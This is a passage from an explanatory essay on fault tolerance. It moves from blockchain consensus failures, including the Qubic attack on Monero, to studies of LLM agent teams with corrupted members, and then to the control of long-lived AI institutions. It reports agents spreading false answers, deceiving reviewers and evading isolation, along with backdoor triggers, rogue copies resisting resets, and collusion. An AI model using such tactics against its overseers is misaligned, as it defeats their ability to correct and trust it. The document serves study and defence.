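Developers therefore urge operators to spread across different programs, a practice they call *client diversity*. After the Holesky incident, ChainSafe planned to divide its own validators equally among the five execution clients. If the whole network had done so beforehand, validators running the three faulty programs would have held 60% of the stake, too little to justify the invalid chain but enough to stop the valid one from becoming final. Equal shares protect the network fully against a bug in one program, but a mistake shared by four of the five could still make an invalid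 chain final.

A bug in Prysm tested this on Ethereum's main network in December 2025. It made Prysm nodes repeatedly recompute old data, and the share of validators voting fell by roughly Prysm's share of the network. That was less than a third, so the other programs could keep finalising blocks. Coinlive reported that the faulty code had been on a test network for a month without causing the same trouble. Participation recovered to more than 95% within hours, after operators changed a setting.

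*Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* proposes building diversity into each validator. Several operators running different programs would hold parts of one signing key, and the validator would vote only if enough of them agreed. If they disagreed about which checkpoints were justified, it would abstain, which costs some stake but doesn't lock it into the invalid chain. If such validators held 30% of the stake and abstained, and 90% of the rest followed an invalid chain, that chain would have 63% of the stake, too little to become final. The operators would not compare the full contents of blocks, because small network delays would make them disagree constantly, so they might still help to justify an invalid checkpoint before they noticed the split and abstained.

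### The Monero reorganisations

On Holesky, honest operators supported an invalid chain by accident. In August 2025, a blockchain project called Qubic began a deliberate campaign, which it advertised as a "51% takeover", against Monero, a cryptocurrency that weights votes by computing power. The disputed blocks could all be valid, so the contest was over which of them would count.

Qubic used *selfish mining*, in which a miner who finds a block keeps it secret and builds on it while everyone else works on the old chain. If the miner gets two blocks ahead and then publishes its blocks, the network switches to the longer chain and discards the blocks that others found in the meantime.

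Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified 13,782 of Qubic's blocks and found that Qubic never held a lasting majority. It produced 23.38% of all blocks on average. Its share exceeded 50% in some hours but never reached 51% over a whole day.

Qubic still rewrote part of the record on 14 September, when it released a hidden chain that replaced 18 blocks and invalidated about 117 transactions, according to ForkLog. This required finding 19 blocks before all the other miners together found 19. The chance of that in any one attempt is about 1 in 5,000 at a steady share of 23.38%, compared with 1 in 2 at 50%. A short burst of computing power can therefore do much more damage than the average suggests. By Nakamoto's table, 15 blocks are enough protection against a steady attacker with 25% of the power, but this reorganisation could undo payments with as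 many as 17 blocks on top of them.

Nakamoto had argued that even a greedy attacker with a majority should find it more profitable to follow the rules. Qubic earned less than it would have by mining honestly, but it carried on. Lee and Kim point out that an attacker may benefit in other ways, for instance by weakening a rival currency, and they leave Qubic's motives open. Outspending an attacker works as a defence only if the attacker cares about losing money.

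Monero's users responded partly outside the protocol, as Ethereum's developers had. They monitored Qubic's internal traffic, reconstructed some of its hidden blocks and passed them on to the network, so Qubic lost the advantage of keeping them secret. Qubic then made its traffic harder to read.

### Larger networks in 2026

Bitcoin split briefly in August 2026 over BIP-110, a proposal to limit non-financial data in transactions. Its supporters ran a program that rejected any block that did not signal support for it. Their chain gained two blocks in eight hours (In Bitcoin We Trust, *8 Hours, 2 Blocks, 0 Survivors*, 2026), while the main chain would normally gain about 48. When a chain loses miners, Bitcoin makes its puzzles easier only after 2,016 blocks, which would have taken the minority 11 months at that pace. The chain stalled, but Faridi reported later that month in *Bitcoin Improvement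 Proposal* (2026) that supporters planned to revive it.

The year's $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance involved far more money than was at stake in the Monero attack, but the thieves didn't need to win a vote. The National's *Binance lost $6.3bn to hackers. So how secure is blockchain?* (2026) reports that the blockchains, including Bitcoin and Ethereum, were never compromised. They processed the transfers because each one carried a valid Binance signature.

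## Teams of language model agents with corrupted members

Language model agents are language models that carry out tasks in several steps and can use tools or message one another. They produce text, which is harder to compare than the hashes Ethereum's validators vote on. Two hashes can be checked for an exact match, but two uncorrupted agents may word the same answer differently, and two answers that share most of their words may contradict each other. A team of agents therefore needs a way to judge whether votes match in meaning, and often another language model does this.

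Agents that exchange messages can also persuade one another. In Byzantine agreement, a sound copy keeps following its program even when a corrupted copy lies to it. A sound language model agent may instead adopt a false claim it reads and pass it on, so the number of corrupted agents can grow while the team is deciding.

### Agreeing on a number

Some experiments avoid the problem of wording by having agents agree on a number. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), each sound agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success only if all the sound agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it, whichever number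 that was.

Even without corrupted agents, only 41.6% of 600 games succeeded. Teams of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and teams of 16 only 33.3%. The model mattered more than the size of the team. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Warning the agents about possible attackers when there were none also lowered the success rate, from 75.4% to 59.1% for Qwen3-14B.

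Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four corrupted agents to a team of eight uncorrupted agents running Qwen3-14B, and played 25 games with each number of corrupted agents. A single corrupted agent made success much rarer. Most failures were games that ran out of time, and few games ended with a wrong result.

The stopping rule may explain part of this. Stopping required two-thirds of the votes, which meant at least eight when there were three or four corrupted agents. All eight uncorrupted agents therefore had to vote to stop in the same round unless a corrupted one joined them, and the corrupted agents' instructions recommended voting to continue in most situations. The attack was otherwise mild, because corrupted agents had to send everyone the same message.

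These teams met the 3f + 1 bound with up to three corrupted agents. But the bound only means that a suitable algorithm exists, and agents told in plain language to agree may not follow one. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) therefore used ordinary code to filter the agents' proposals. Fifteen sound agents running a small Llama model had to agree on a whole number, while some corrupted agents pushed for high numbers and others for low ones. Before an agent saw the proposals, the filter removed the B highest and the B lowest, where B was the number of corrupted agents.

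Suppose seven agents, two of them corrupted, propose 2, 21, 24, 25, 27, 30 and 49. The filter removes the two lowest and the two highest proposals, leaving 24, 25 and 27. If a corrupted agent's proposal survives, at least one of the two proposals removed at each end must be sound, because only one other agent is corrupted. The agents therefore never see a number outside the range of the sound proposals.

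In sets of ten games, the filter raised the success rate from 10% to 100% with two corrupted agents, and from 30% to 100% with four. It also worked when Anand and Pappas set it to remove six proposals from each end, even though at most four agents were corrupted. This is useful because a defender rarely knows exactly how many agents are corrupted. The filter even worked beyond the 3f + 1 limit, but only because these corrupted agents proposed extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker could evade it by staying within the range of the uncorrupted agents' proposals. The filter also requires values that can be ranked from lowest to highest, which texts cannot be.

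Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that the classical guarantees don't carry over to language model agents, because these agents are random and opaque and the corrupted share can grow. Randomness and opacity seem the weaker reasons, since the classical theorems already allow corrupted copies to do anything and don't require anyone to know which copies are corrupted. The theorems do require sound copies to follow the algorithm, but Anand and Pappas's results suggest that ordinary code can do much of this for them, at least for numbers. The growing share is a more serious objection, because the theorems assume at most f corrupted copies, and code that counts votes correctly can't stop agents from changing one another's answers.

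### Scoring answers instead of counting votes

In some systems, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. A corrupted leader can waste a round. An uncorrupted leader can also win approval for a mediocre answer. If seven agents each approve any proposal at least as good as their own, the fourth-best answer gets four votes and passes.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, propose a system without a leader:

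1. Worker agents answer the question without seeing one another's answers.
2. Evaluator agents give every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores by a broadcast method that ensures they all hold the same ones.
4. For each answer, they treat each evaluator's five scores as a point in five-dimensional space and find the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others.
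5. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

When each answer gets a single score, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If three sound evaluators give an answer 80, 84 and 90 and two corrupted ones give it 0, the corrupted scores lower the average from about 85 to about 51, but lower the median only from 84 to 80.

This system correctly answered 71 of 100 questions from a hard multiple-choice test. Jo and Park estimated that a vote with a two-thirds quorum would get 64 right and a simple majority vote would get 50, but they did not run those votes. They assumed that the leader always had the worst answer that could still win enough support, so real quorum votes would probably have done better.

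In a test with eight sound evaluators, six corrupted ones could not get a corrupted worker's answer selected, but seven could, even though the sound evaluators were still in the majority. The geometric median behaves as if each evaluator's scores pulled on it with one unit of force. If seven corrupted evaluators give identical scores, the median stays exactly on those scores unless the other eight pull with a combined force of more than seven units, which requires them to pull in nearly the same direction. Fewer corrupted evaluators are therefore needed when the sound ones disagree more.

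In one example, the uncorrupted evaluators scored the same correct answer anywhere from 19 to 100 out of 100, and a wrong answer received a much higher final score. The corrupted workers' answers were easy to mark down because they contained advertisements. A subtler wrong answer would start with higher scores and need less help from corrupted evaluators to win.

### Letting the recipient judge

Votes can also count for more when an agent is more confident. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes a rule of this kind and reports that it held up under extreme conditions. But a corrupted agent can claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the rule against agents that did so, and designed an alternative in which the recipient judges each answer:

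1. Each agent writes an answer and gives it a score from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours in the network and scores the answers they send back.
3. Of the answers that it scored below its own, it discards the lowest, up to a limit of F, the largest number of unreliable neighbours that the designer expects.
4. It revises its answer in the light of the remaining ones, or keeps it, and the next round begins.

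With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 calls to a model, compared with seven for a vote on the first answers.

A reliable agent is guaranteed never to keep an answer that it scored below every reliable agent's answer. To keep one, it would have to discard F others with scores at least as low. Those would also come from unreliable neighbours, making F + 1 unreliable neighbours in total, one more than the limit. The network also needs enough connections to avoid splitting into isolated groups when each agent discards F answers.

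This protection depends on the scores the agent assigns, so it is only as good as the agent's judgement. If an agent gives its own wrong answer 0.9 and its neighbours' correct answers 0.8, it discards the correct answers first. Lee and colleagues identify this kind of overconfidence as a key way the method can fail.

The table shows how often the strongest agents in each team were right before and after six rounds, in networks where every agent could message every other.

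| Team and task | Agents report their own confidence | Recipients judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o mini, 2 GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1 corrupted; 100 maths problems | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 4 GPT-5, 2 GPT-4o, 1 corrupted; 30 common-sense questions | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| 4 GPT-5.6 Sol, 3 corrupted; competition maths | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Recipient judgement was clearly better than trusting the sender. But in the last row, a plain majority vote before any discussion would have been right every time, because four of the seven agents always started with the correct answer. Exchanging messages introduced errors even with the filter.

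Weaker agents improved more than stronger ones. In a team of small open models, accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 42% to 55% for the two weak agents and from 68% to 72% for the four stronger ones, despite one corrupted member. Lee and colleagues tested only one simple attack, on teams of seven and nine agents.

### Certifying agreement by meaning

A signed record of a vote normally covers only the verdict. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried to make it cover the reasons too. Ten agents, two of them corrupted, judged whether evidence supported a climate claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and explained why.

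The system took the largest group of agents that gave the same verdict. It turned each member's text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. If at least 2f + 1 of the embeddings (here, five) were close enough to one another, the system combined them and the agents signed a hash of the result. If they were too far apart, the system could certify only the verdict or give no result.

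Xu and colleagues found a flaw in their own rules. On one claim, five sound agents answered "insufficient" and three answered "support". The two corrupted agents also answered "support", which tied the vote at five each, and the published tie-break rule favored "support". The five "support" texts were similar enough for the system to certify that verdict, although only a minority of the sound agents had chosen it. Without a tie-break, "support" would have needed three corrupted agents to win. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixes the flaw, and it reduced the share of claims with a certified result only from 90% to 88%.

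If f agents are corrupted, a lead of more than f votes guarantees that the winning verdict was also the most common one among the sound agents, because the corrupted agents can have added at most f votes to it. With two corrupted agents, the lead must be at least three. Requiring this lead reduced the share of claims with a result to 72%, or to 64% when the corrupted agents could read the other answers before writing their own.

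Xu and colleagues proved that comparing meanings can't certify any additional results with this guarantee. Matching texts guarantee the verdict only if more than (n + f)/2 of them match, which means at least seven out of ten. Any other verdict then has at most three votes, so the lead is at least four, and counting the verdicts would have certified the same result.

Comparing the meanings of answers did not keep false reasoning out of the results in a pilot test with ten claims. The corrupted agents gave the same verdict as most of the sound ones but supported it with false reasoning. For every claim, the system certified a result that included this reasoning.

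The embeddings failed because sound agents' explanations differed more from one another than from the false ones. The system accepted texts within 0.65 radians (the distance between embeddings is an angle), but it would have needed a limit of 0.99 to accept 90% of the sound texts. The typical false explanation was only 0.58 to 0.85 radians from the centre of the sound ones, so a limit that loose would also have accepted it.

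Counting the words that a text shared with the others worked better than using embeddings. In a larger test with 200 attacks, the word count caught between 38% and 80% of them, depending on the type of attack, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of sound texts. Embeddings caught at most 8%. But an attacker could probably defeat the word count by reusing the sound agents' vocabulary to say something different.

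The format of the answers made the biggest difference. When agents had to answer in six words or fewer, the typical distance of a sound answer from the centre fell from 0.43 to 0.02. Answers that short are nearly identical strings, so ordinary code can compare them without a model to interpret their meaning. However, the vote then no longer covers the reasons behind the answers.

### When a model counts the votes

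If the answers are long, a language model often reads them all and picks one or summarizes them. That model is a single voting mechanism, so the team can't be more reliable than the model.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily wording can sway a language model judge. Fourteen models marked maths solutions that contained deliberate errors, with and without added persuasive language that had no bearing on the maths. The persuasive language raised the marks given by all 14 models, by up to 8% on average. GPT-4o, the most resistant, gave marks up to 4.2% higher. Larger models were not much more resistant, and changing the judge's instructions only partly reduced the effect. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

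An 8% increase changes the winner only in a close contest, but contests may well be close, because faulty solutions got fairly high marks even without persuasion. One of the larger judges, Qwen 2.5 72B, gave them average marks between 2.6 and 3.6 out of 5, depending on the test.

A model that summarises has the same weakness. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025), several agents each held part of a text and advised a final model, which answered questions about the whole. Removing the one deceptive agent raised accuracy by 15% to 45%, even though the final model then had no access to that agent's part of the text.

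A reviewer can also make an unsupported claim look checked by repeating it as fact. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) includes tests in which one agent tried to deceive another into approving code. Some reviewers approved the code without being told anything demonstrably false. Most of these approvals still relied partly on claims about the wider system that the first agent could not have known to be true, and the reviewers repeated these claims as fact.

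A panel of judges removes the single point of failure, but it helps less than its size suggests because uncorrupted models often make the same mistakes.

### Talking before voting

Even in teams without corrupted members, discussion can add little to a vote or make it less accurate. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the gain from debate among agents to the majority vote at the end. With one small model, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single agent and 76.9% for a vote without discussion. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), debate always lowered the accuracy of the vote on a test of common-sense questions.

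*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets out two mathematical models of debate. In one, discussion can beat a majority vote on the agents' first answers under certain conditions. In the other, the agents influence one another symmetrically, so individual answers change but the expected share of correct ones stays the same.

An attacker breaks that symmetry by influencing the other agents without being influenced by them. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, with zero, one or three of them repeatedly asserting the same plausible false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each sound agent for its own answer in a separate exchange hidden from the others. The table gives averages over six models and three sets of questions.

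| Attackers among ten agents | Sound agents that ended with the false answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 44.8% |
| 3 | 60.5% |

Huang and colleagues did not hold a vote, but these figures show how one would probably have gone. Before the discussion, almost no uncorrupted agent gave the false answer, so with three attackers it would have lost with about three votes out of ten. After the discussion, about four of the seven uncorrupted agents would have voted for it too, so it would have won with about seven.

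Adding more sound agents hardly helped. A single sound agent facing a single attacker ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time. In a team of ten with one attacker, the rate on the same questions was 39.3%, not a statistically significant difference. Starting with the correct answer didn't reliably protect the agents either. Two of the models had answered 85% of one set of questions correctly beforehand, but with three attackers, one gave up 25% of those correct answers and the other gave up 80%.

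With three attackers, sound agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it openly in only 19.7%, so anyone reading the conversation would have missed most of these errors. Agents that still had the right answer openly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns. Agents may stay silent in this way even without an attacker. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026) found that diffusion of responsibility made agents in teams check less and ignore more problems than agents working alone.

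The false answer also spread from one sound agent to another. A sound agent's chance of adopting it in a given round was 9% if no other sound agent had adopted it, and 66% if at least five had. About 80% of the eventual damage had occurred by the fourth round, so a defender has little time to step in.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes this spread as an epidemic with three processes: an agent goes wrong by itself, others copy it, and some of them notice and stop. Agents that very rarely start a harmful plan may still readily continue one that reaches them as another agent's established plan. Testing agents one at a time would then greatly underestimate f for the whole team. Restarting a corrupted agent may also not be enough, because the harmful plan can survive in messages and shared files, where the agent may read it again.

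Corrupted agents may even act against uncorrupted ones. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), harmful ideas spread through small teams of agents and redirected their work. Some affected agents discussed converting or "purging" the unaffected ones. If such a team could vote to remove members, it might expel the ones that were still uncorrupted.

On this evidence, a team that may have corrupted members should record its votes before any members communicate. This requires agents to be truly isolated until they vote. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

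## An institution run by copies of AI minds

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a false answer spread to much of a team within a few rounds of discussion. An institution meant to keep the same goals for millions of years would also have to guard against much rarer changes, because they would add up over that time. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could make such an institution feasible. Nobody has built one, so the case for it consists of arguments and calculations.

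The scenario assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. AI systems would carry out all the institution's essential work, and the institution would be strong enough to hold off every rival. Its builders would also have to know how to give an AI system the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Even then, the goals could change later through damage or drift. *Damage* alters the stored data that make up a system, as when radiation flips a bit. *Drift* alters a system's goals as it keeps learning, even though its hardware and software work correctly. Copies can help with both, but a vote has to compare bits for damage and judgements for drift.

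### Keeping a petabyte for a billion years

The institution would store its goals as complete minds. These could be emulations of human brains, or AI systems that had discussed with the founders how the goals apply in a wide range of cases. When a question came up that the founders had never considered, the institution could start up a stored mind and ask it.

Finnveden estimated what it would take to keep one petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) intact for a billion years. The estimate uses an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day for ordinary computer memory. At that rate, a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. To prevent this loss, the system would keep several copies of each bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day. A bit would then be lost only if most of its copies flipped on the same day.

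With three copies of each bit, the chance that two flip on the same day is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 × 10⁻²². Multiplying by the number of days and bits gives about two million wrong bits at the end, though Finnveden's figure is a million. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, which has a probability of 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻³². The chance of even one error in the whole petabyte is then 1 in 10,000.

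An earthquake or a careless deletion could still destroy all five copies at one site. Finnveden assumes that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and that the institution replaces lost data within a day. With five sites, and so 25 copies in total, there is a 99.96% chance that the sites never all fail together in a billion years. The institution needs only one surviving site, rather than a majority, because missing data is obvious in a way that a flipped bit is not.

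The result depends on several assumptions:

- Errors strike independently. If a fault in the reset program corrupted most copies of a bit once in ten million years, it would do so about 100 times in a billion years.
- The flip rate is right. Finnveden considers it pessimistic, since other kinds of storage are more stable than memory. If it were ten times higher, the risk with five copies would rise from 0.01% to nearly 10%.
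- The reset happens daily. Finnveden chose this interval somewhat arbitrarily, since more frequent resets might add errors of their own. Monthly resets would raise the risk to nearly 9%.
- A working civilisation supplies electricity and replaces old hardware. Voting can't rescue a disk that has lost its magnetism.
- Errors in the voting itself are negligible.

Finnveden makes the last assumption on the condition that the design prevents voting errors from affecting several copies at once, which might require somewhat more than five copies. If one circuit counted the votes for a bit and wrote the result to all five copies, a single miscount would change that bit permanently, and one miscount in 3 × 10³¹ votes would be enough to double the risk. If each copy instead had its own voting circuit, the next day's vote would correct a miscount, as in Lyons and Vanderkulk's design with tripled voting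 circuits. Even if each circuit erred as often as a bit flips, the risk would rise only to 0.08%.

Devoting 24/25 of all storage to spare copies could put a civilisation at a disadvantage against rivals. Finnveden answers that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, need this much protection.

### Minds that have to learn

This kind of storage would preserve the original mind, but the institution also needs minds that act, and those have to learn. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AI minds are similar, learning something new might occasionally shift their goals, and error correction would then preserve the changed goals.

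They therefore want to give as little power as possible to systems that have been learning for a long time, and suggest several ways to do it:

- **Resets.** A system whose task needs little background returns to a tested state often, much as Spire restores its copies on a schedule. It has less time to drift, and testers only have to check how it responds to short inputs.
- **Supervision.** Research takes systems that keep learning. Copies that have spent much less time on the subject have to approve each new insight or design.
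- **Fresh judges.** For an important decision, the institution starts up several copies of the original mind. Each receives a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order, and the copies can advise on how to brief further copies. If their verdicts depend on the order, that is a sign of drift.
- **Majority votes.** Many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question independently, which removes drift that is effectively random.

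The rest of the institution could follow one central interpretation of the goals, with supervisors checking that every system intends to obey it. This would make the judges' decision binding but create a single point of failure. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several sources of interpretation, which would settle their disagreements before anyone acted on the result.

### Choosing between different good plans

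When judges have to decide what to do, each may come up with a different sound plan, so that no plan has a majority. Finnveden and colleagues would let one or a few systems propose plans and require a majority of judges to approve a plan as safe, even if they don't think it's the best.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had worked out a similar scheme called *reliability amplification* in 2016. He wanted to build a strong AI system by combining many decisions of a weaker one. If a result depends on ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of being corrupted, the result is corrupted nearly 10% of the time, so he needed to make each decision more reliable before combining them.

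In the scheme, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which a copy can support more than one proposal. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most support. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of being corrupted. Exactly one of the three is corrupted about 3% of the time. If the uncorrupted copies can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the corrupted copy wins a third of these votes, and the error rate is still 1%. If they can always tell, the error rate falls to about 0.03%, the chance that two copies are corrupted at once. If the corrupted copy wins one vote in ten, the error rate is about 0.3%.

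The improvement therefore depends on how well the copies judge one another's proposals. In Christiano's example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no vote can bring the error rate below 1%. On long tasks, choosing one copy's first step may also commit the group to a plan that only that copy understands, so the copies would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

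Christiano also warned that a corrupted copy much more intelligent than the others could steer them towards failures too subtle for them to notice. Exact copies avoid this at first, since they start with equal abilities. But letting them talk before they propose anything looks risky in light of Huang and colleagues' results.

### Arguments that sway most copies

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that errors are independent only on a small scale. A meteor that hits a computer affects all its bits at once, and a persuasive argument could likewise affect all copies of a mind. If the argument has more than a 50% chance of swaying each copy, adding copies makes a corrupted majority more likely, just as adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs where most programs fail. Briefing the copies differently helps only if the argument's effect depends on how they encounter it.

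Copies that haven't heard the argument can serve as a reference. The institution could give them a summary of what the better-informed copies now want and ask whether acting on it would break a rule that the uninformed copies never wanted broken. But a summary that leaves out a crucial fact can make a good decision sound terrible. Finnveden and colleagues therefore call for either a strict definition of a faithful summary or a very high bar for objections, though a high bar would also let some drift through.

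If an idea kept causing disagreement, a cautious institution could settle for a safe option and use weak AI systems to recognise the idea and keep it away from other minds. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress. But the institution can avoid an idea only after somebody has noticed a problem, and an idea that is persuasive even in summary might never cause visible disagreement.

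A corrupted system might also behave well until it received a particular signal. The signal could be the prime factors of a sufficiently large number, which testers couldn't produce but the system could quickly check by multiplication. If every copy had the same hidden flaw, they would all pass every test, then misbehave at the same moment and vote unanimously. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever such an unprecedented input appears, but that would fail if the supervisors were copies with the same flaw.

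### Who may sound the alarm

Testing can spread drift to the testers, because they see the same information as the system they test. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore let "just a few" testers sound an alarm if they suspected that the others had drifted. The institution would then reset both the tested system and the testers to an earlier state.

A majority rule would fail in this situation because most of the voters would have drifted. The table compares three quorums for raising an alarm among 20 testers. It assumes that testers drift or make mistakes independently, and that every tester who hasn't drifted notices the problem.

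| Testers needed for a reset | Alarm sounds if each tester drifts with 80% probability | False alarm if each tester has a 1% chance of a mistaken suspicion | Corrupted testers who can force a reset | Corrupted testers who can prevent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 18% | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.1% | 3 | 18 |
| 11 | 0.06% | Almost never | 11 | 10 |

A quorum of three avoids most false alarms and still catches most cases of widespread drift, but it also lets three corrupted testers force a reset whenever they like. A reset only returns everyone to an earlier state, so they can't use it to give the institution new goals, but they can stop it from learning. They could block any discovery they disliked by sounding the alarm after selected tests. In LOCKSS, four malign voters out of 20 can also force an alarm, but library staff then investigate, and an institution run entirely by AI might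 have nobody outside it to do that.

A reset also erases the uncorrupted testers' memory of what went wrong, so they may encounter the same idea again and raise the same alarm. To prevent this, the institution would have to keep a record outside the minds it resets, but that record might pass on the harmful idea.

The earlier state must also be sound. If the drift began before the institution saved that state, the reset brings it back. An attacker who replaced the saved version could then use a single alarm to install a corrupted mind everywhere, just as the intruders at the Saudi plant tried to change all three processors through one workstation. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about threats to a dominant institution, because centralised power might allow a hack to cause problems worldwide. A small minority can therefore have the right to call a reset,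 but changing the saved version should take at least a majority.

### Restraining a rogue copy

A copy that has gone wrong might resist a reset. *“Redundant” AI alignment*, a blog post, models whether other AI systems could restrain it. Each system has a capability and some chance of going out of control. If M others work together, their strength is the sum of their capabilities, multiplied by a × M⁻ᶜ. The exponent c sets how much strength they lose to collaboration as M grows, and a is below 1 if escaping is easier than capturing. They succeed if their strength exceeds the rogue system's capability.

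Suppose there are ten systems with a capability of 1 each, and one goes rogue. If c is 0.5 and a is 1, the other nine have a combined strength of 9/√9 = 3. But the post assumes that a rogue usually has an advantage, because it can hide its intentions until the best moment. The middle of the post's range for a is about 0.37, which gives the nine a combined strength of about 1.1, barely enough to restrain a rogue with a capability of 1.

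The post reports runs of the model over a wide range of settings, with an average 5% chance that a system goes out of control. While the systems' capabilities were fairly similar, the risk of a successful escape was at most 15% in 95% of cases with ten systems, and almost always 1% or less with 200. Once repeated improvements had spread the capabilities far apart, a risk above 10% was quite likely even with 200 systems.

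Exact copies have equal capabilities, which is the favourable case in this model. But the model leaves out collusion, and copies of one mind may be especially likely to go wrong for the same reason and side with each other. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of emulated human minds ready to sacrifice themselves for their group. Shulman argues that their close coordination could help solve global problems, but could also increase the risk that these groups override human values.

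### Can anyone compare goals?

Detecting drift requires a way to tell whether a copy's goals have changed. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that goals sit in a part that others could inspect. He argues in *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* (2017) that small parts that encode values are harder to isolate in larger and more complex systems, because many parts influence what the system does. Tomasik adds in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that advanced AI may be a society of interacting parts without any overall goal, so what it pursued would change as the balance among the parts changed.

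Not knowing where a mind's goals are is a bigger problem for comparing minds than for copying them. The institution can copy a whole mind bit by bit without that knowledge. But a copy that has learned something differs from the original in many places, and a majority vote on the bits would erase its learning along with any drift. To keep the learning, testers have to judge the copy by its behaviour or find a way to read its thoughts.

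Improving the minds would add risk. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI that modifies itself a billion times without proving each change correct will almost certainly go wrong. Even if each change had only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, the chance that all of them would succeed is 37%. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers, and having several testers with more computing power check each decision. The institution could also stop improving its AI.

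Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Computer software is immortal, yet it "consistently rots", and firms, cities and nations often outlive their original values. A stored mind would stay intact, but it would have to catch up with a changed world before it could judge anything, and its values could drift as it caught up. Tomasik quotes Hanson's view that competition would shift the values of AI systems even if each system stored its values in a small, protected module. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the institution has no serious competitors.

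They are most confident about an institution that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could survive without any progress. They acknowledge that none of their arguments rules out every source of drift.

### What the vote would preserve

The fresh judges treat the original goals as correct. If those goals contain a moral mistake, every judge shares it, and a copy that discovers the mistake may look just like one that has drifted. Finnveden and colleagues warn that their methods could suppress changes that come from reflection, though they hope many institutions would welcome such changes. They also warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe.

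They think it might be good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Some stability may even be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. Hanson is more worried about the central power this would require, because a power strong enough to protect reflection could also lock in its own values.

Resets may also wrong the minds involved. Finnveden and colleagues write that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if done to human minds, and that the interests of AI systems might matter morally too. They think it may be possible to design minds that such treatment doesn't harm. Shulman suggested that emulated people could consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values diverged. But an institution that can choose which mind to copy could pick one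 that will consent. Resets triggered by the minority alarm would also erase the recent experience of testers who had not drifted, including those who reported the problem.
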